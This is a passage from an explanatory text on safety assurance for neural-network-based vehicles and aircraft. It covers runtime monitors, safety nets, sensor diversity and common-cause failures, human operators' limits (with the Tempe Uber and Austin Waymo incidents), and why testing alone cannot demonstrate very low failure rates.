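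The main advantage of runtime assurance is that engineers can retrain the primary controller without repeating the proof for the monitor and backup. However, the monitor needs a value for d. Auto GCAS can look up the terrain in a stored map, but the shuttle's monitor can't look up pedestrians this way. If it gets its obstacle data from the camera model, it will calculate that the road is clear whenever the model misses a pedestrian. Reviewers should trace the monitor's inputs to their source, because a diagram with separate boxes for "model" and "monitor" can hide this mistake.

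The handover to a backup can also fail. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler (1991) consider a computer with a spare, where the chance that the pair fails during a ten-hour mission must be at most 2 in a million. The switch to the spare must then succeed in more than 99.95 percent of failures. Showing this takes about 20,000 injected faults, or two weeks of testing at one a minute. For a system of five computers with a target of one in a billion, it would take over a million faults and almost two years. Johnson and Butler recommend designing the system so that no single fault can bring it down, and using a formal proof in place of most of those tests.

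### Limits on what the model can command

A monitor can also adjust a command instead of replacing it. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) mix the primary's command with a backup manoeuvre. Well inside the limits, the primary's command passes through unchanged, and the backup's share grows smoothly as the aircraft nears a limit. They tested this on a modified F-16 with limits on g-force and altitude, and a geofence (a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross). In 14 scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

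A human flew the aircraft, so the flights did not test the system on a neural network's commands, although the method doesn't depend on who or what issues them. Fourteen successes are also too few to show much about rare failures. The main support for the method is a mathematical proof, which again assumes an accurate model of the aircraft.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would rejoin a formation. The plan includes testing the collision avoidance and geofence with a scripted controller in place of the network. Any builder should test such protections this way, because a network that behaves well during testing may never trigger them.

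Limits on commands stop a model from doing something extreme, such as steering hard at full speed. They don't help when an ordinary command within those limits is dangerous, as when a shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian and continues at 25 km/h.

### Safety nets for known errors

If engineers can find all of a neural network's errors in advance, they can store the correct answers. This is possible for the networks that compress the advice tables of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. A second, smaller table, called a safety net, contains the correct advice for exactly the entries the networks get wrong.

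In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built safety nets for two simplified, open-source versions of the system: HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They trained networks of many sizes, five times each, to find which combination of network and table used the least memory. The smallest combinations had networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units.

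They then ran the chosen networks on every point of the original tables' grid and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In use, the system first looks for the input among these stored corrections and runs the network only if it finds no match. The correction counts below are calculated from the other figures.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
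| Grid points in total | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Stored corrections | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Networks and corrections together | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Tables alone would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while one current flight computer has 512 MB. The combined system, a network plus a list of corrections, gives the same advice as the original table at every point on the grid. A poor network only makes the list of corrections longer. Because the grid contains every case that the network has to reproduce, the team could even train and test on the same data, which would be a serious mistake with a pedestrian detector.

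There is no such guarantee between grid points. Real headings vary continuously, so the system rounds each one to the nearest grid value, and HCAS has only 41 values for a full circle, on average 9 degrees apart. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over whole regions instead. The sizes in HCAS also won't carry over to a real aircraft, since each part has 53,792 points in HCAS but would have about 1.2 billion in the full turning system.

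In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated every way an encounter could develop under the advice of similar networks. They proved the result safe, provided that both aircraft manoeuvred within assumed limits. When they loosened those limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

A safety net works for functions with a finite list of inputs and a known right answer for each. Other precalculated control tables may qualify. A pedestrian detector does not qualify, because nobody has a table of right answers for all possible images. Storing the images it got wrong wouldn't help, since the camera will never record exactly the same image again.

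### Inputs unlike the training data

The measured miss rate applies only in the conditions in which the shuttle's developers tested the camera model. A monitor can detect when the shuttle leaves those conditions by measuring them, for example with a light meter and a rain sensor. It can also compare each image, or the features that the network extracts from it, with the training data and raise an alarm if the difference is too large.

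Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis and Operational Design Domain*, measure the conditions around a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and trace it back to causes such as fog, poor light and speed. While the car drives, a probability model uses current measurements of these conditions to estimate how likely the object detector is to be working correctly. This estimate matters a great deal in their example because the car's emergency brake reacts only to obstacles the same detector found.

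They also use simulations to learn the limits of safe operation automatically, but the rules they print contradict each other. For the same light, visibility and sun angle, two rules disagree on whether a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather is within the safe conditions. An engineer would notice this in a list of seven rules but might miss it in a list of 700.

Comparing images directly can catch conditions that nobody thought to measure, such as a smeared lens, but the alarm threshold is hard to set. If the monitor flags 1 percent of normal images and the camera takes 20 a second, it will raise 720 false alarms an hour. Requiring several flagged images in a row reduces false alarms but delays the shuttle's reaction. Because the shuttle needs only 3.2 metres to stop from 10 km/h on a dry road, it can also respond to an alarm by slowing down, then stop only if the alarm persists.

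Neither method catches errors on ordinary inputs. A model can miss a woman in a dark coat at dusk even when the scene is well within its intended operating conditions and similar to its training data.

### What a second sensor adds

Only a different source of information can reveal a pedestrian whom the camera model has missed in ordinary conditions. Suppose the builder adds a second sensor that also misses one conflict in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both miss the same conflict with a probability of

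10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

That is one in a million, still ten times too many. Now suppose that 5 percent of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the second sensor miss, such as heavy rain. The shared part is 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. Each sensor's remaining misses amount to 0.95 × 10⁻³, and these coincide only by chance:

5 × 10⁻⁵ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)² = 5 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.09 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

Both sensors therefore miss the same conflict about 5 times in 100,000, and the shared cause accounts for 98 percent of these joint misses. At one conflict an hour and 12 hours of service a day, the shuttle would fail to brake for a pedestrian about every four and a half years. The builder who assumed the sensors failed independently would have predicted one such failure in about 230 years.

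| Share of the camera's misses with a shared cause | Conflicts that both sensors miss | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 in a million | 10 times too many |
| 0.1% | 2.0 in a million | 20 times |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 110 times |
| 5% | 51 in a million | 510 times |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail together. Improving the second sensor tenfold hardly changes the result if the shared 5 percent remains. Adding a third sensor doesn't help either if the same rain makes it fail too.

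### Separately written programs that failed together

The idea that separate development leads to independent failures was applied to conventional software before it was applied to neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, a wrong majority is extremely rare.

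*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a 28th program they had good reason to trust.

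Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in roughly 130 cases. They did so in 1,255, and in two cases eight failed at once. The statistical test decisively rejected independence. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

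The experiment used one problem, student programmers and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) reports that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result.

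One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody. This probably applies to neural networks as well. Two networks with different structures but the same training images learn from data with the same gaps and the same mislabelled pedestrians. A builder who adds a second network should therefore count how often both networks miss the same person before claiming any benefit.

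Butler and Finelli go further, arguing that nearly all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming that the versions fail independently. In their example, three versions each fail once in a million inputs and process one input a second. If failures are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong in an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

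Testing also can't establish whether the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would still probably find no joint failures, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

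### Making the causes of failure different

Designers can still remove shared causes of failure, even if they can't prove that none remain. Butler and Finelli themselves consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults are independent in computers with separate housings, power supplies and shielding. Johnson and Butler write that diverse designs are generally accepted to increase reliability, although nobody can measure the gain at very low failure rates. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, the shared cause of failure that most concerns nuclear engineers in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

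Sensors that work on different physical principles are more diverse than two programs that process the same image. A first list of causes for the shuttle might look like this.

| Cause | Camera | Laser scanner | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Impaired | Works | Works |
| Low sun | Impaired | Mostly works | Works |
| Heavy rain or fog | Impaired | Impaired | Mostly works |
| Pedestrian behind a parked van | Fails | Fails | Mostly fails |
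| Failure of a shared power supply | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Shared software that discards small objects | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The lower half of the table shows why buying different sensors isn't enough. Separate power supplies and software can deal with the last two causes, but only a lower speed or a ban on parking helps with the van. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

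A simple monitor adds another kind of diversity because it does a different job from the neural network. For example, a program that brakes for any solid object within 14 metres doesn't have to recognise a person, so clothing that confuses the network need not affect it.

Suppose these measures reduce the shared causes from 5 percent of the camera's misses to 0.1 percent. Both sensors then miss the same two conflicts in a million. If a fence also cuts conflicts from one an hour to one every 20 hours, the shuttle meets its target of 10⁻⁷ an hour. The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percent, because to measure it the builder would have to collect thousands of conflicts that the camera missed, which means millions of conflicts in total. Staged tests in rain, glare and darkness can find large shared causes much sooner, but they can't show that no others exist.

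### Vehicles that can stop and aircraft that cannot

When two sensors disagree, the system often can't tell which is right, but it doesn't have to if it can stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg. If their results differed, the signals turned red. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system. The aircraft still had to fly and land, so it needed backup procedures that worked without the system.

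According to Hobbs and colleagues, ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can fall back on stopping in a safe place, whereas fixed-wing aircraft can circle safely. Circling gains time only while the fuel lasts. If a fixed-wing aircraft relies on a neural network to find the runway and the network fails, it needs another way to land, using either a pilot or equipment that is reliable enough on its own. Its fallback is therefore much harder to build than the shuttle's.

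Stopping isn't always safe either. A shuttle that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train, and one that stops at an ambulance entrance may block an ambulance and cause a patient's death. The shuttle should enter the crossing only if there is room for it on the far side. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites existing methods that check before a manoeuvre whether a fallback is feasible. It adds a check on whether the vehicle can still complete its journey afterwards, because a series of individually safe decisions can leave the vehicle stranded.

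### The cost of false alarms

If the shuttle brakes when either sensor detects someone, it misses only the pedestrians whom both sensors miss, but it stops for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both detect someone, it stops for fewer false alarms but misses every pedestrian whom either sensor misses. With independent sensors that each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, requiring both to agree means missing about two in 1,000, which is worse than using either sensor alone.

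Even a good protective system can produce mostly false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. The camera misses a pedestrian about once in 1,000 hours. If the second sensor causes an unnecessary hard stop every ten hours, there will be about 100 unnecessary stops for each one that protects somebody. If one hard stop in 5,000 breaks a frail passenger's hip, the shuttle will cause this injury once every 50,000 hours, which is 200 times as often as the town allows it to miss a pedestrian. A broken hip is usually less serious than a pedestrian's death, but the hazard analysis has to include it.

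In aviation, too, the current collision-avoidance system, TCAS II, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload, according to Christensen and colleagues. ACAS X is its intended replacement.

If the shuttle waits for three images that agree, it avoids many false alarms but travels about a metre further at 25 km/h. It can also brake gently from further away. At 1 m/s² it needs 28 metres to stop instead of 14, so it will slow down for more people who never step into the road. Passengers will complain about the remaining delays, and staff may make the sensor less sensitive or switch it off. The builder should therefore log every false stop and every settings change, and treat a changed threshold as a change to the safety design.

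## Giving people a role they can perform

Many builders rely on a person to catch the errors that the sensors and monitors miss. The builder of the hospital shuttle could have an operator watch the cameras from a control room, and could then state in the safety assessment that she will step in if the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian. This costs little and reassures anyone who asks who is in charge, but it makes the shuttle safer only if she notices the failure, understands it and acts in time.

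### Watching a machine that seldom fails

With the two sensors in the earlier example, the shuttle fails to brake for a pedestrian about once in 20,000 hours of service. An operator who watches it for 1,300 hours a year would see a failure about once in 15 years. If the builder made the shuttle ten times safer, the operator would probably retire without ever seeing one.

People's performance declines when they watch for a long time and little happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists a long time on the task, too little stimulation and a low rate of critical events among its causes, and all three apply to the shuttle's operator. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, describe the same problem in drivers of partially automated cars on motorways, who have almost nothing to do, yet must respond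 at once if the car doesn't.

*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared supervising a self-driving car with driving manually, in people who had kept to their usual sleep schedules. They felt sleepier, reacted more slowly, had more lapses of attention and nodded off more often when supervising. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* summarises another experiment, which used four production cars (a Volvo, a Tesla, a Nissan and a Cadillac). Drivers' vigilance fell further with partial automation than without it, but the effect varied considerably in size between the cars, so design makes a difference.

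People also stop checking a system that is nearly always right, which researchers call automation complacency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed the research and found evidence of complacency in air traffic control, in aviation crashes and in the grounding of a passenger ship. The less often the automation fails, the worse people are at detecting its failures. A builder therefore can't test an operator with one error every ten minutes and assume the operator will catch errors at the same rate on a shuttle that makes one a year.

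Automation bias is a related tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it. Suppose the shuttle signals that the road is clear, and the operator must confirm this before it sets off. After 5,000 correct signals, she may well confirm without looking. EASA warns that people can also trust a system too little. An operator who has dealt with 100 false alarms may dismiss a real one.

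### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the moment a vehicle prompts its driver to take control until the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually count an input once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 percent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. An earlier analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average was 1.14 seconds. The drivers were probably trained testers who expected failures, so ordinary drivers may not do as well.

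The time drivers need depends heavily on the situation. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were about as fast. In another, in which the drivers had been reading, older drivers needed 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61.

Some drivers also take much longer than average. Young drivers who were on the phone in heavy traffic took 3.66 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.24. If their times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for such data, about 43 percent need longer than the average, one in 100 needs more than 7.5 seconds, and one in 1,000 needs more than 9.6.

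At 108 km/h, a car covers 30 metres a second. The last column below adds the 64 metres the car needs to stop when braking firmly at 7 m/s².

| Takeover time | Example | Distance before the driver acts | Distance until the car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Average in the manufacturers' cars | 34 m | 98 m |
| 2.72 s | Average in the literature | 82 m | 146 m |
| 7.5 s | Slowest 1 in 100 on the phone | 225 m | 289 m |
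| 25.7 s | Longest in a study without time pressure | 771 m | 835 m |

A camera that detects a stationary lorry at 150 metres would give the average driver just enough room, but it would give a driver who reacts slowly far too little.

Danger can also continue after the driver's first input. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the shortest time to collision (the time until the vehicles would touch if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. A safety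 assessment therefore can't treat the hazard as over once the driver has touched the brake. These findings don't prove that the handover caused the danger, because the gap was already closing and might have closed further under the automation.

Liang and colleagues found that drivers handle a takeover better when they are asked with some time to spare, but that very early requests can seem like false alarms. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. That requires a reliable way to assess the driver's state, and the tools are still poor. According to the *Preface*, one study tested four algorithms for detecting distraction. The algorithms were right about half the time when drivers were not distracted, and one was right only 30 percent of the time when drivers were highly distracted.

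### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records and a camera facing the operator.

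| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has detected nothing yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
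| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Its sensors had tracked her for more than five seconds, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

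Uber had introduced the one-second suppression to prevent hard braking for false alarms. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard and the operator could take over, but nothing alerted her that the suppression had begun. If the braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent a collision, the car would slow gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate British test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

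The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

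Her conduct was hard to excuse, but Uber could have predicted it. In the months before the crash, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, even though it rarely checked the videos unless someone reported a problem. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, leaving the remaining operator to record unusual events on a tablet as well as watch the road.

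Uber later restored the second person, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and ended the suppression. It reported no increase in false hard braking, though it was now testing at no more than 25 miles an hour instead of 45.

### A wrong answer in Austin

When a driverless car meets something it can't resolve, it can stop and send a question to a remote assistant in an office, who can answer without taking over the driving. According to Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress it had never used remote driving for its robotaxis on US roads.

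NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic to stop. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

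Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The incident happened a month after Waymo told the regulator about a recall to update its cars' software. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer.

The Waymo was already in a safe state when the agent's answer caused it to leave that state. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and reports that all of them claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office says the Austin case casts doubt on this claim, which seems right. The senator also wants standards for where agents work and for connection delays, which Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) says each company now judges for itself. Limits on delay are useful because an agent may be looking at a scene that has already changed, but requiring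 agents to work in the United States would have made no difference in Austin.

The shuttle's builder can learn more from how the car used the answer. Suppose that when the road is blocked, the shuttle's own check wrongly finds it clear in one case out of 1,000, and the operator makes the same mistake in one out of 100. If the shuttle sets off only when both find the road clear, and their mistakes are independent, it sets off wrongly in one case out of 100,000. If her answer alone decides, it sets off wrongly in one case out of 100, ten times as often as with no operator. She should therefore be able to keep the shuttle stopped on her own authority, but a single "no" from her shouldn't be enough to release it while its sensors still indicate a possible danger.

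### Who should have the last word

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the "sole decision-making authority" in civil aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that would give AI even limited authority in safety-critical settings at the technology's present stage. It argues that people can anticipate situations, whereas an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of its operational design domain, or produce made-up ones without alerting the user.

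EASA's classification allows for more autonomy, up to Level 3B systems that no one can override. This may have little practical effect for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050.

The main argument against the association's position is that some decisions leave no time for a human to respond. Auto GCAS could save the unconscious F-16 pilot only because it didn't need his consent, and the shuttle's emergency braking can't wait for an operator either.

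Human intervention can also add errors, as it did in Austin. Before the Tempe crash, another Uber operator took control to avoid an oncoming car in his lane and hit a parked car. This is weak evidence that intervention does harm, because the automated system might not have reacted, and a head-on collision would have been worse. Two anecdotes don't show how often people make things worse, but a builder can estimate this for a particular task by simulating what the system would have done without each takeover.

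The pilots have the better case for human authority when the situation is unusual and there are minutes to decide, such as when choosing where to land with a sick passenger and a closed runway. Their case is much weaker when a person would have to respond within a second or two, because insisting on human authority then makes someone responsible for an outcome she can't change. Human judgement over the use of force raises further questions, which have less to do with reaction times.

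### Making the role workable

EASA asks for a clear and workable human role, including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, because a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

For the shuttle, the builder should first measure how long operators take to respond correctly to an alert, including the delay in the video link. The builder should test the people who will do the job, preferably near the end of a shift, and design for the slow ones. The machine has to handle any hazard that develops faster than they can respond.

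The operator also needs information that doesn't come only from the model. If her screen draws boxes only around pedestrians the camera model has detected, she is likely to overlook one it missed. An unprocessed image and a separate display of the laser scanner's data give her a chance to notice that pedestrian. An alert should state what is wrong and sound when the problem begins. In Tempe, that would have been at least a second earlier than it did.

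She has to be able to use her authority to stop the shuttle. The stop button must work even when the model or the main computer has failed, and her employer shouldn't penalise her for stops that turn out to be unnecessary. If managers count delays but not near misses, operators will soon learn to let the shuttle continue.

Training helps but is not enough. The operator in Tempe had completed a three-week course that covered jaywalking pedestrians. Operators also need regular practice with failures they would otherwise almost never see. The builder can insert staged errors into ordinary shifts and count how many the operators catch. This keeps operators alert and gives the safety assessment a measured detection rate instead of an assumed one.

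Cameras that monitor attention are useful, but they can miss glances away from the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* investigated two crashes in which Ford cars using the BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, according to CNN (2026), and the driver monitoring missed glances away from the road. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the NTSB now wants such monitoring systems to warn about repeated short glances. In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, for example, the operator looked down 23 times, but only seven of those glances lasted three seconds or more, so an alarm set at three seconds would have missed the other 16.

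Finally, the workload has to be neither too light nor too heavy. Suppose each shuttle in a larger fleet needs help at random times, on average once every two hours, and each request takes three minutes on average to handle.

| Shuttles per operator | Share of her time spent on requests | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | About 1 minute |
| 20 | 50% | About 3 minutes |
| 30 | 75% | About 9 minutes |

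With a single shuttle, she would be busy for less than two minutes an hour and would struggle to stay alert. With 30, she would be under pressure to answer quickly, which makes careless answers more likely. The averages also don't account for related requests. If fog triggers requests from 20 shuttles at once, she has an hour of work waiting, and the builder needs either more staff on call or shuttles that can safely wait in place until she responds.

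## Showing that the reliability target is met

Calculations show that the hospital shuttle can meet its target of at most 10⁻⁷ harmful misses an hour, but they rely on figures nobody has measured, such as the share of the camera's misses that the laser scanner also misses. The most direct check is to run the whole shuttle and count its failures. This works for modest targets, but confirming a rate of one harmful miss in ten million hours takes a very long time.

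### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the shuttle fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability that it completes n hours without a failure is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

This equals 0.05 when λn is about 3. A shuttle with a failure rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing the test without a failure, and statisticians call 3/n the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. One failure during the test raises the 95 percent bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

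For 3/n to equal 10⁻⁷, n must be 30 million hours. A thousand shuttles running without pause would need 3.4 years to accumulate that many. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces similar figures from an annex to IEC 61508, including the same 30 million failure-free hours for a function in frequent use at safety integrity level 2.

The camera model's own limit is much easier to check. The model may miss at most one conflict in 1,000, so 3,000 conflicts without a miss are enough. At one conflict an hour and 12 hours of service a day, one shuttle would encounter that many in about eight months.

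But a camera that only just meets the limit, missing exactly one conflict in 1,000, has a 5 percent chance of passing this test, and even a camera ten times better fails about a quarter of the time. A longer test fails fewer good cameras. With about 7,800 conflicts, the developers can allow up to three misses and still make the same claim, and the better camera fails less than 1 percent of the time. They have to choose the length before they start, because a team that extends the test after each miss will eventually pass with a camera that is not good enough.

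The 3,000 conflicts must also be representative and independent. If they come in groups of ten that the camera either detects or misses together, the test supports only a limit of one miss in 100. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for such dependence by giving the system a separate probability of failing again just after a failure.

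Testing the parts separately still requires the 30 million hours. The rest of the system must fail in no more than one in 10,000 of the conflicts that the camera misses. Showing this takes 30,000 missed conflicts, or 30 million conflicts in all.

### Targets that would take centuries to test

Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test an aircraft computer whose permitted probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure gives only a crude estimate of the failure rate. If the computer handles ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 in a mission, and the permitted probability of failure per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

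Repairing the program during the test doesn't make the target achievable. For program A1, whose failure rates fell steeply at first, the model predicts that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Systems that seldom have to act are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same calculation gives 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli thought this would rarely help, since systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and somebody has to check every answer.

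Road deaths are more frequent, but still too rare for test driving to show quickly that a fleet is safe. In the 2016 RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its rate was no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars were actually 20 percent safer than human drivers, the same fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, for an 80 percent chance of proving it, and 215 billion miles if they were only 5 percent safer.

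Daniels and Tudor object to the whole approach because it assumes that software has the same chance of failing each time it runs. Their counterexample is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They also deny that running a million copies for an hour is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours. Testing a thousand new shuttles for 3.4 years would not detect lenses that turn cloudy in their fifth year.

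These are good reasons to treat 3/n as the best case. Daniels and Tudor would prefer to see evidence, before the software enters service, that it is safe for its intended use. But for a component with known errors, that evidence has to include a failure rate.

### How much other evidence adds

Testing is seldom the only evidence of reliability. The builder may also have made similar vehicles before, followed a careful process and proved some properties of the code. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined how far such evidence can make up for missing test hours.

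They first consider an observer with no prior opinion about the system. After t hours without failure, this observer should put the probability of a further s hours without failure at t/(t + s). By this formula, a shuttle that has run for 10,000 hours without harming anyone has an even chance of doing so for another 10,000, and a 10 percent chance of doing so for another 90,000. A buyer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before the test begins that the system is that reliable.

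A builder's record can't easily justify such a belief. If all of n earlier projects met their targets, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes out of ten, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the shuttle misses its target. Even this assumes that the shuttle resembles the earlier projects, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two software projects are. Combining the builder's record with a long test gives an observer more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain was not dramatic.

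Later writers often quoted them as having set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected that reading because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considered about 10⁻⁴ feasible with random testing that matches real use, and engineers have tested a nuclear reactor's protection system this way. The camera's target of one in 1,000 is easier to show than that, but the whole shuttle's target of one in 10 million is a thousand times stricter, so its builder needs other methods.

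### Simulation and how to validate it

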